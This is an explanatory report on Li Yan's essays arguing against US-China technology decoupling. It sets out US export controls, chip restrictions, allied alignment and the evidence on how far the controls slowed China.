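# Li Yan's analysis of US-China technology competition and decoupling

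## Who Li Yan is and which US measures the essays answer

Li Yan is an analyst of US-China relations at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. In English-language essays since 2019, Li has argued that US efforts to decouple in technology harm both countries. Decoupling means deliberately cutting the trade, investment, research and supply links between two economies. Li instead proposes "benign competition", in which each country improves its own technology without obstructing the other's.

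The essays appear on China-US Focus, a commentary website of the China-United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong. They are short opinion pieces, and many respond to something a US administration had just done or announced, so they are hard to follow without knowing those measures. The author's name also causes confusion, because CICIR apparently employs two senior researchers called Li Yan.

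### Two authors named Li Yan

The *Li Yan* author page on China-US Focus lists Li as director of CICIR's President's Office and includes essays up to March 2026. Three months later, Fudan University in Shanghai launched an AI policy journal, CGAIG's *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026). Its first issue has an article by a Li Yan whom the editors identify as director and research professor of CICIR's Institute of Science, Technology and Cyber Security. That article is about how states might cooperate on AI risks, while the China-US Focus essays are about US policy.

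Older records point to two careers. The Institute for Security and Development Policy (ISDP) in Stockholm has twice hosted a visiting fellow named Li Yan from CICIR. According to ISDP's 2011 *Li Yan* profile, the fellow that autumn came from CICIR's Institute of American Studies and worked on relations between the Chinese and US militaries. According to ISDP's 2014 *Li Yan* profile, the fellow late that year was a woman who had joined CICIR's information security institute in 2001, had become a deputy director in charge of internet governance research, and was studying for a doctorate in information security.

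The 2014 fellow's career leads fairly directly to the technology institute. The 2011 fellow looks more like the essayist, because China-US Focus has several pieces by Li from 2020 on military dialogue and the risk of a clash at sea. That match is an inference from subject matter, since neither organisation makes the connection. ISDP's 2014 profile complicates it a little by listing two papers, one on internet governance and one on the "global commons" and US-China military relations, which was the 2011 fellow's topic. Either one person wrote both, or ISDP's website combined the work of two people with the same name. The second seems more likely, because ISDP placed the 2014 fellow in information security from 2001 onwards and mentioned no time in American studies.

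Many different Chinese names become "Li Yan" in Latin letters, so Chinese characters would normally settle whether the essayist and the technology institute's author are the same person. The institute's author is 李艳. *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024), a set of five short pieces from the China Social Sciences Network, includes a May 2024 commentary under that name and lists the author as executive director of the same institute. The English pages of China-US Focus give the essayist's name only in Latin letters, so the characters cannot be compared. None of these records lists one person as holding both posts. The evidence suggests that they are two people but does not prove it.

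It is safest to treat the two bodies of work separately. In this report, "Li" alone means Li Yan of the President's Office, who writes on US policy, not Li Yan of the technology institute, who writes on internet and AI governance.

### CICIR and the Ministry of State Security

CICIR studies all areas of international affairs, with the United States as its main subject. The fullest short description of it in English is *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, a US intelligence unit that analysed foreign media and other public material. The profile counts CICIR among China's most influential think tanks and ties it to the Ministry of State Security, which it describes as the country's top intelligence agency. It adds that Chinese media rarely acknowledge the tie. The profile is a rival government's reading of published media and includes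 no information from inside the ministry.

Later descriptions agree that CICIR is tied to the Ministry of State Security but differ on how closely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translates Chinese policy writing for English readers. In a 2026 entry, CSIS called CICIR "affiliated with the Ministry of State Security". Its editors used a stronger phrase, "under the direct supervision of" the ministry, to introduce a 2021 article by Wang Honggang, who then directed CICIR's Institute of American Studies. Supervision suggests that the ministry has authority over CICIR's work, while affiliation could mean little more than a formal link. Readers can't tell from either phrase who chooses the topics or who clears a text before publication.

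Li works for a state institution under an intelligence ministry, so an essay from that office openly attacking Chinese policy would be very surprising. Readers can expect the criticism to be aimed mainly at Washington, and silence about Beijing's own restrictions does not mean that Li found them harmless.

Li's tie to the ministry is not evidence that the ministry commissioned or edited a given essay, or that its officials agree with it. Nor does the tie make Li's factual claims false. If Li writes that a ban on sales to China costs American companies money, readers can check that against the companies' accounts, regardless of who employs Li.

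Wang, another senior CICIR researcher, wrote *Understanding China's Strategy towards the United States* in Chinese for Chinese strategists. In Wang's account, the US side was eager to decouple, while China was doing everything possible "to maintain integrated bundling", meaning to keep the two economies tied together. Li's essays against decoupling urge American readers towards the same result. The essays therefore fit the strategy as Wang understood it, though that does not show that anyone coordinated the two. Wang also wanted China to move from a mainly defensive posture to one with "both offensive and defensive capabilities", a theme missing from Li's 2019 essay on technology competition. Li may well be sincere, but an essay in English for foreign readers need not include everything that CICIR's researchers tell each other.

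### How an export control works

Many of the US measures at issue are export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or to sell to listed buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department writes and enforces the controls on civilian goods with military uses. For example, a cloud computing company in China might want to buy A100 processors, which are used to train AI models. Nvidia designs these chips in California, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan.

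Nvidia first has to check whether its chip is on the bureau's Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive goods by their technical specifications and gives each class a code. The A100 computes and communicates with other chips fast enough to fall under a code that the bureau created in October 2022 and that requires a licence for China. If Nvidia applies for one, Commerce officials consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. In 2022, the policy was to presume refusal for chips of this class going to Chinese companies. A company that ships without a licence risks heavy fines, and its managers can go to prison.

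Most Chinese companies could buy a slower chip, one below the thresholds on the list, without a licence. The rules are stricter for customers on the Entity List, the bureau's register of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, has been on the Entity List since May 2019. A seller needs a licence to send Huawei almost anything that falls under US export rules, including ordinary parts.

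Companies could easily avoid both lists if TSMC could ship chips straight from Taiwan to China, since the chips would never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule is meant to prevent this. It applies US export rules to foreign-made goods that meet two conditions. The maker must have produced the good directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology, and the good must be going to a destination or buyer that the rule specifies. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American machines, and chip designers depend on American software, so almost all advanced chips meet the first condition.

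Huawei designed its own phone processors and paid TSMC to make them. No American firm was party to these sales, but in May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to cover chips Huawei designed. TSMC, which could not run its factories without American tools, stopped taking new orders from Huawei.

The mechanism depends on the transfer of a chip, a machine or a technical file. A Chinese developer can instead rent time on A100s in a data centre in a third country. The developer sends in data and gets back a trained model without any chip entering China.

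### US measures from 2018 to 2026

The first Trump administration began by targeting individual companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department imposed a seven-year ban on American companies supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, because it found that ZTE had made false statements while settling a case over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE's main business nearly stopped, and in July the administration lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. In August Congress passed a defence act that prohibited federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, widened government screening of foreign investment, and told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies for control. In December Canadian police, acting on a US request, arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer.

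In *Benign Technology Competition*, the first of the essays on this subject, Li (2019) cited the pressure on Huawei, the procurement bans, the limits on investment and the Meng case as signs that Washington now put competition ahead of cooperation, and argued that such measures served neither country. The essay is dated 26 February 2019, about eleven weeks before Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List and more than a year before it extended the rule on foreign-made chips. Li was therefore already calling the policy decoupling when the restrictions were much lighter than they later became.

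In late May 2020 President Trump also barred entry to graduate students and researchers from China with links to institutions that support the country's "military-civil fusion" strategy, its programme for sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Four weeks later Li published another essay on decoupling. According to China-US Focus's summary of the essay, the moves against cultural exchange and advanced study were the least likely of all the US efforts to work.

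Joe Biden kept the controls on Huawei and extended the policy from named companies to whole classes of technology. In May 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken summed up the approach as "invest, align, compete", and Li published a response within the week. On 9 August 2022 Biden signed the main investment, the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside about $52.7 billion for the US semiconductor industry. Most of the money was for factory subsidies, and companies that took them had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued controls on advanced chips for AI and supercomputing and on the machines for making them.

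Li's essay on chips appeared on 18 August 2022, shortly after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. According to the summary on China-US Focus, chipmaking had become "an important chess piece in the geopolitical game". Li could have had the subsidy law and the earlier controls on Huawei in mind, but not the October rules, which came later and went considerably further than anything before them.

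The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with limits that varied by group of countries. It would also have required licences to export some model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The second Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before most companies would have had to comply.

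The repeal did not reflect a softer US stance towards China. Tariffs between the two countries had passed 100 per cent in April 2025, and in the autumn both governments announced new export controls. The US Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on the list. China announced licensing rules for rare earths, the metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts. The rules also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese material. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

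American analysts were cautious about the pause. In the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's collection *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group called it a "tactical truce". She expected it to hold for the rest of 2026 because each government had learned how much economic pain the other could still cause. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with a large programme on export controls, was less sure. According to its *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the administration had "effectively paused any new competitive actions toward China", to the point of not retaliating for Chinese cyberespionage. But Congress had just written limits on American investment in Chinese technology into law, and in late December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission had restricted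 imports of foreign drones from every country. In January 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew its own plan, which was aimed at Chinese drones. CNAS warned companies not to plan on a lasting break with the earlier trend.

China-US Focus summarises ten of Li's essays from January 2025 to March 2026. They cover Trump's diplomacy, the strain on US alliances, and American domestic politics, and none of the summaries mentions a chip rule. The closest to technology is the first essay, on how right-wing populism might interact with "effective accelerationism", a belief among some technology executives and investors that innovation should go as fast as possible.

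In November 2026, US policy turned to remote access to chips, with a rule on rentals that let developers in China use processors abroad without importing them.

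## The argument that decoupling harms both countries

Li's case against all these measures starts from a claim about interdependence, which Li set out in a few paragraphs of the February 2019 essay *Benign Technology Competition*.

### Li's argument in 2019

Li argued that no country can make technological progress by relying only on itself. The United States is strong in science and technology but lacks "absolute power" in them. It depends on foreign suppliers, markets and research institutions.

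Li's example was the F-35, an American fighter aircraft developed with extensive international cooperation. According to AviationPros' *F-35 Fighter Deliveries on Hold Over Use of Chinese Components*, Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 300,000 parts from more than 1,700 suppliers. But the countries that helped develop the aircraft were American allies, so the example shows that the United States needs other countries, not that it needs China.

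To complete the argument, Li wrote that countries now hold different places in a global industrial chain and that China has a "dominant position in some fields". Li did not list these fields, but claimed that China's "huge market and data resources" were indispensable for AI, so the United States would need China's cooperation to develop it. Li concluded that decoupling would be hard to achieve and would greatly hinder America's technological development.

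Nearly all of this argument concerns American losses. The claim that China would also lose is based only on the general premise that no country advances alone, and Li gave no estimate of either country's losses.

Li accepts that the two countries will compete, and proposes "benign competition" as the alternative to decoupling. In benign competition, each country advances by upgrading its own technology and working with others. In "malignant competition", a country destroys others' technological development and restricts international collaboration, which Li thinks cannot bring real progress. By these definitions, a subsidy for an American chip factory is benign and a ban on selling chips to Huawei is malignant. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was mixed, because its subsidies came with limits on expansion in China. China's 2025 licensing rules for rare earths would also count as malignant,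 although Li wrote the definition with American policy in mind. Benign competition also requires the two countries to keep cooperating in key fields and to deal jointly with the social and economic problems that AI causes.

Li cited a paper by two scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as American support for the argument. *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* warns, as Li reported, that fencing off the US technology sector from China would slow down breakthroughs, make American companies less competitive and raise costs for consumers. The scholars took this list of harms from Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks. It began with one that Li left out, that the United States would "cede ground to Chinese competitors".

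The Brookings scholars also recommended policies at odds with Li's argument. They wanted Washington to protect a few key technologies aggressively, a strategy known as "small yard, high fence", and to harmonise export controls with allies. They listed plentiful data among China's advantages but cautioned against overstating this advantage, because Google and Facebook each had more users than China had people. Li's source therefore supports the claim that broad decoupling would hurt the United States, but it also supports narrow export controls.

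### Students and supply chains

In June 2020, Li extended the argument from goods to people in *Putting the Pinch on Chinese Students*, a response to President Trump's entry ban on some Chinese graduate students and researchers (Li, 2020). Li thought the ban was meant to stop research secrets from leaking and to separate the two societies as well as their economies. Li objected mainly on political grounds, arguing that contact between students and scholars steadies the relationship when the governments are at odds, so cutting it is most dangerous when competition is most intense. Li added that many American universities and research institutions expected the restrictions to hurt US innovation.

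Li predicted that shared interests would "fundamentally correct" the policy in the long term. As evidence of resilience, Li noted that the United States had more than 360,000 Chinese students in the 2018–19 academic year, 1.7 per cent more than the year before. But that count predated the ban, so it could not show that exchanges would survive it.

The correction has not come so far. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, was written after the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, and it predicts a further decline in scientific contact. The institute agrees with Li about the harm, though. It argues that China now leads in much of science, so blanket cuts would leave Americans unable to follow the most advanced research.

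Li mentioned the worry about research secrets but did not discuss whether it was justified. US officials took it seriously. According to Brookings' *The deception and detriment of US-China cultural and educational decoupling*, which is critical of their approach, FBI director Christopher Wray described China in 2018 as "a whole-of-society threat". The Justice Department then began its China Initiative, under which it treated some cases as "academic espionage".

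*Responsibility for Global Stability* (Li, 2022), an essay of 3 August 2022, is mainly about Taiwan and a phone call between Xi and Biden on 28 July, and it mentions supply chains only briefly. Li listed supply chain disorder, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine among several shocks to the world economy. In the closing paragraph, Li suggested that joint projects to "break the bottlenecks of international supply chains" could help the two governments get back into the habit of cooperating. Li did not identify the bottlenecks or blame them on US controls. According to Xinhua's *Xi underscores need for China, US to maintain communication on important issues* (2022), Xi spoke more directly on the call, saying that attempts at decoupling would not help the US economy and would make the world economy more vulnerable.

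### The American security reply

Like Li, senior American officials have said that full decoupling would hurt both countries. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, Yellen (2023) called a full separation "disastrous for both countries" and denied that the Biden administration wanted one. She also said that the administration would not compromise on its national security concerns, "even when they force trade-offs with our economic interests".

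On this view, an export control can be worth having even if it costs American companies a lot of money. The government has to weigh those losses against the value of denying the Chinese military a capability, such as the computing power to design weapons. Li shows that there are losses, but not that they outweigh this benefit. A government that cares about its lead over a rival might even accept a policy that hurts both countries if the rival loses more.

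To answer this objection, Li would have to show that controls fail to deny the capability, that they damage American technology enough to weaken the US military too, or that they make conflict more likely. Li touched on the military damage with the F-35 example and on the risk of conflict in the 2020 essay, but did not develop either into a reply. Judging whether controls deny the capability depends largely on the evidence about chips.

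Interdependence can also give one country power over another. *Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), published a few months after Li's first essay, rejected the common view that global networks make countries depend on each other more or less equally. Networks tend to develop hubs that carry a large share of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable domestic institutions can gather information from that traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off from the network (the "chokepoint effect"). In financial messaging between banks, the United States and its allies can do both. On the internet, the United States can gather information but lacks the domestic institutions to cut other states off.

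Chipmaking fits this account, because the links that Li gave as a reason not to decouple allowed Washington to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Some Chinese scholars see supply chains similarly. *技术权力视角下美国对华技术竞争及中国应对*, an article on US-China competition and "technology power", describes how a country can use a central position in the global supply chain to gain the initiative in its own economic development.

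The F-35's reliance on Chinese material later became a security concern. In September 2022 the Pentagon suspended deliveries because a magnet in the aircraft contained a samarium-cobalt alloy from China, which US law prohibits. According to Aviation Week's *Revelation of Chinese Magnet Supplier Triggers F-35 Delivery Crisis*, all 850 jets delivered by then had Chinese material in the magnets. Lockheed had already chosen a replacement supplier. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that deliveries resumed on 8 October and that jets could have compliant parts as early as November. The aircraft depended on China, but officials saw that as a fault to fix, and in this case the fix was quick.

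Rare earths were a harder problem for Washington, which suspended a control of its own to get China's 2025 licensing rules suspended. This is good evidence for Li's claim that China holds positions in the chain that others need, and equally good evidence for Farrell and Newman's argument, because China used one of those positions as a chokepoint.

Some Americans make a version of Li's argument that takes the rivalry between the two countries into account. *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, argues that American companies in China earn revenue, learn from a critical market and spread US-built technology, and that forcing them out would weaken the United States and give Chinese companies greater scale. This answers the security case more directly than the claim that both countries lose,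 because it addresses which country ends up stronger.

### What happened to Chinese and American companies

The economists Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) have tested part of the claim that both countries lose. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, they used patent citations to measure decoupling. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so if Chinese and American patents often cite each other, inventors in the two countries are using each other's work.

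The measure uses two ratios. Let *c* be how readily Chinese patents cite American patents, divided by how readily they cite Chinese ones, after adjusting for the number of patents in each country. Let *u* be the same ratio for American patents citing Chinese ones. Then:

- Decoupling = 1 − (*c* + *u*) / 2
- China's dependence on the United States = *c* − *u*

Decoupling is 0 if inventors cite foreign patents as readily as domestic ones, and 1 if they never cite the other country's patents. If *c* is 0.10 and *u* is 0.04, decoupling is 0.93 and China's dependence is 0.06.

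In Han and colleagues' January 2022 draft, decoupling between the United States and China averaged 0.93, compared with 0.51 between the United States and the European Union. The two systems were always largely separate, but they grew steadily closer after 2000. China's dependence on the United States rose until 2009 and then fell. The draft also reports signs of renewed decoupling from 2018, but the period is too short for them to be conclusive.

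The economists then used data from 2007 to 2019 on listed companies with at least one patent to test whether a company's results changed in the years after its main field of technology became more decoupled. They allowed for differences such as size, age and research spending. Han and colleagues' August 2022 slides give the estimated effects of a rise in decoupling as large as the entire fall between 2000 and 2019. A year after such a rise, Chinese companies would have 12.4 per cent more patents, but their return on invested capital would be 0.6 percentage points lower and their market value relative to assets 3.0 per cent lower. Their productivity would fall by 2.3 per cent over two to three years. The economists explain that Chinese companies were "reinventing the wheel", inventing more themselves but gaining less from it. They found no significant effect on American companies on any of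 these measures.

This supports Li on the harm to China, about which Li wrote very little, but not on the harm to the United States. But the American result is less certain than this suggests. In the January 2022 draft, decoupling also lowered the valuations of American companies, by about half as much as those of Chinese companies. The later slides, which used a slightly different measure of valuation, no longer showed a significant fall.

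The study also leaves out much of what Li meant. Patent citations track the spread of knowledge, so Nvidia could lose all its Chinese customers without any change in who cites whose patents. The company data in the draft end before the major chip controls. Han and colleagues think American companies were barely affected because the United States still led in most fields. That protection may weaken, because by their measure China was already ahead in 42.9 per cent of technology classes by 2019.

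The evidence better supports Li's other claim, that decoupling would be hard to achieve. After US sanctions through the Entity List, companies in the sanctioned sectors became less decoupled from American technology. They performed worse, as did downstream companies, which build on the sanctioned sectors' technology. But upstream companies, whose technology the sanctioned sectors use, became more productive and produced more high-quality innovations. Chinese industrial policy did not bring decoupling either. Companies in industries that Beijing picked for support in 2012 became more integrated with US technology, and their valuations rose. However, Han and colleagues' 2026 summary reports no measurable gain in their productivity or the quality of their innovation.

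*Technological Decoupling?* (2024), a World Bank working paper, also found that US sanctions reduced the number and quality of patents at targeted Chinese companies, mainly because those companies collaborated less with American inventors. As in the work by Han and colleagues, the measured loss is only on the Chinese side.

### Whether American AI needs China

Li's claim that the United States needed China's cooperation to develop AI has turned out to be wrong. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They took the lead while Washington was steadily cutting technology ties with China.

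Chinese developers are not far behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models roughly indicates the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. One estimate in the discussion of that analysis put DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, five to nine months behind comparable American models. The gap was smaller in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5, on a composite score in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*.

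A weaker version of Li's claim could still be true. American AI might have advanced faster with closer ties to China, even though America leads, because decoupling could have slowed both countries. American researchers also never stopped working with China, and in 2023 Yellen noted that the two countries were still each other's most significant scientific collaborators.

Data now looks like the less important of the two resources that Li called indispensable. Chinese users' records would have helped with the face recognition and shopping recommendations of 2019, but today's language models learn largely from text that developers can collect worldwide. The market may matter more. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as mainly a question of economics, in which revenue pays for further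 investment. If that is right, losing Chinese customers leaves American developers with less money to invest, even though they have kept their lead without that revenue.

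## Chip controls and technology alliances

Li writes about chips mostly as part of how Washington organises other countries against China. Five essays from May 2022 to October 2024 discuss chips and chip subsidies this way. Li says little about what the chip controls block or how well they work.

### Li's essays from 2022 to 2024

The earliest essay, *Blinken's China Policy Speech* (Li, 2022), responded to the "invest, align, compete" speech. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) observed that the policy in the speech "focuses mainly on non-China actors", meaning the United States itself and its allies. Li took this focus as a sign that Trump's trade war and "technological blockade" had not achieved America's stated goals. Li therefore expected Washington to turn to "system pressure", using allies and international institutions to limit China's room to develop.

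Li noted as evidence of failure that US-China trade had kept growing and that inflation had given many Americans a reason to want tariffs removed, but neither fact concerns technology. The blockade's main target was Huawei, whose revenue fell by almost 29 per cent in 2021, after it lost TSMC as a supplier and sold its Honor phone brand.

Pelosi's trip to Taiwan that August led to Li's closest look at chips. In *What Happens After Pelosi?*, Li (2022) suggested that Pelosi's contact with TSMC might have more practical significance than the landing in Taiwan. Li argued that the chip industry has made Taiwan more valuable to Washington. Li wrote that US military figures wanted to use Taiwan's strength in chips as a "silicon shield" to set back reunification, and that Biden had proposed a chip alliance with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (Chip4). Li expected such groupings to complicate the Taiwan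 question. The "chess piece" line on Li's author page does not appear in the essay.

The idea of a "silicon shield" is older than Li implied. The journalist Craig Addison used the phrase as the title of a 2001 book on the theory that the world's need for Taiwanese chips deters a Chinese attack. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Li cited in the same paragraph, is hard to reconcile with a plan to rely on that shield, because its subsidies were meant to reduce American dependence on Taiwan. Chip4 led to a few meetings of officials but no joint controls.

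This essay's page lists Li as deputy director of CICIR's Institute of American Studies, which makes it more likely that Li was the 2011 fellow in Stockholm.

Two later essays are about disunity among American partners. Li (2023), in *The G7 and the Decline of Western Influence*, mentioned technology only indirectly, noting that France wanted "strategic autonomy" on China and that Germany was worried about decoupling. Li (2024), in *Progress and Limitations of the Quad*, wrote about the grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, which had set up a working group in 2021 to cooperate on AI and next-generation communications. Li thought that such topics helped to hide the Quad's purpose of confronting China, but that the four countries would struggle to synchronise their China policies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, similarly told reporters before the Quad's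 2024 summit that each member had its own approach to China and that there would be no "Quad approach", according to The Straits Times.

In 2023, Sullivan set out a new economic policy that favoured domestic industry and "friend-shoring", the practice of moving supply chains to friendly countries. Li (2024) argued in *New Washington Consensus* that the CHIPS and Science Act and similar laws had started a subsidy race among rich countries, which would draw investment away from poor ones. Li added that friend-shoring would then make it harder for countries everywhere to build competitive industries.

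This is a reasonable worry, but it is hard to reconcile with Li's 2019 idea of benign competition, which allows such subsidies. Li also did not mention Chinese subsidies. Sixteen days after the essay appeared, China registered the third round of its national chip investment fund, with capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion.

### The US case for chip controls

The Commerce Department justified the October 2022 controls by arguing that China used advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military planning and run mass surveillance. Sullivan had given a broader reason a few weeks earlier, saying that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now needed "as large of a lead as possible". Li's complaint that Washington wants to hold back China's development is therefore fair for this group of technologies, despite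 Blinken's assurance in May 2022 that the United States did not seek to stop any country's economic growth.

Smith and Burack (2025) wrote *Trump Must Protect American AI From China* for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. They expected the AI race to play a decisive role in a "New Cold War" and argued that chip controls had already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips.

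The case for bringing in allies is that the United States doesn't make all the equipment needed to produce advanced chips. American companies lead in several kinds of chipmaking equipment, but ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential tools. If only the United States restricts sales, Chinese factories can buy more from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and American companies lose business without much gain in security.

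### Whether the controls slow China

The controls have held back China's chip hardware. This table compares two Nvidia chips that Washington has at times allowed into China with Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 and a newer Nvidia chip. The speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI training.

| Chip | Trillion calculations per second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
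| Nvidia H20, made for China | 148 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2,250 | 8.0 |

Huawei's 910C is about a third as fast as Nvidia's B200. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking 384 of its chips into one system, which can do more calculations per second than Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent but uses nearly four times as much electricity. The gap was not about to close, since the chip Huawei scheduled for early 2026 had about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

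Huawei also struggles to make enough chips. In August 2023 it released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor made in China without EUV machines. Making such chips with older machines takes more steps and wastes more of the output, though many people saw the phone as proof that the controls had failed. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year.

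Some of China's supply came through gaps in the export controls. CSIS reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies, the silicon cores of chips, from TSMC by ordering them through other companies. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nvidia also legally sold China the H800, a substitute chip it had designed to stay just under the 2022 limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The Commerce Department extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, a year after the first rules.

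Export controls have hurt Chinese models much less than Chinese chips. In late 2025 the Chinese site Huanqiu published Lü's opinion piece *在良性竞争中共同拓展AI边界*, whose title includes Li's term "benign competition" (良性竞争). Lü argued that Chinese models had joined the world's best while the United States was banning sales of advanced processors, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5 in reasoning. Epoch AI estimates a four-month lag, which is less flattering to Chinese models but still small. That is a small gain from such heavy restrictions if the goal is Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible".

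The chips may still have made a difference. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve, and comparing each country's best models measures neither. Chinese models might well have caught up completely without the controls. No one can test this, so the dispute over models will probably stay open, but the evidence on hardware favours Washington.

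The controls also cost American companies money, as Li had warned. When the Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of chips that quarter. Demand elsewhere more than covered the loss, and Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter still rose 69 per cent from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion.

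### Whether US allies align

Allies have followed Washington most closely on chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict more equipment. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which are one step below EUV. The Dutch added older models a year later and more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

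None of Li's five essays mentions any of this. The G7 essay, which describes a divided West, appeared in April 2023, weeks after both governments had announced their equipment rules. Li concentrated on groups that hold summits and issue joint statements, but the most effective technology alliance of those years was an unnamed, unpublished arrangement among three governments.

The arrangement was also loose. The Dutch and Japanese rules took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones, and Chinese factories used the time to stock up. They could also keep buying older machines. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 29 per cent in 2023 to 41 per cent in 2024.

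The United States has used pressure as well as persuasion. In December 2024 it extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. Companies in South Korea and Taiwan got no exemption. In August 2025 the Commerce Department said it would withdraw the standing permissions that let the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their Chinese factories. It later gave them annual licences.

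A Dutch case from the same autumn shows the harm alignment can cause. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. American officials had already told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid Entity List restrictions. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its control order in November.

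By early 2026, Trump's tariffs had strained relations with most allies. In *The West's Posture Toward China*, Li (2026) saw a "profound structural shift" in the visits to China by the leaders of Britain, Canada and Germany early that year. According to the summary above the essay, American pressure "no longer brings automatic alignment". Li gave a mainly economic explanation, arguing that Western countries had harmed themselves by following the United States into decoupling and then learned from Trump's tariffs that their loyalty would not be rewarded.

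One of the essay's main figures is doubtful. Li wrote, citing the German Economic Institute, that Germany lost more than 80 billion euros of exports in 2025 because of its "technology blockade on China". Germany's exports to China were only about 90 billion euros in 2024, so technology restrictions could hardly have cost that much. The figure is close to the value of everything Germany sold to China in 2025, and Li may have mistaken total exports for lost exports. Li also wrote that Canada had scrapped its tariffs on Chinese electric cars, but Canada only lowered them for a quota of 49,000 cars a year.

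Western analysts broadly agree that the alliance has weakened. Chatham House's *Trump’s treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi* (2026) reports that American and allied approaches to China "have increasingly diverged since January 2025", beginning with commercial ties. It adds that unity on China was always more of an aspiration than a fact, which gives less support to Li's word "automatic" than to the rest of the claim. Bloomberg Law's *Why Xi Jinping May Be Playing the Long Game With Donald Trump* (2026) likewise describes allies as using China as a hedge. A more sceptical account in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, finds that allies' doubts about Washington "have not translated into a genuine swing toward China".

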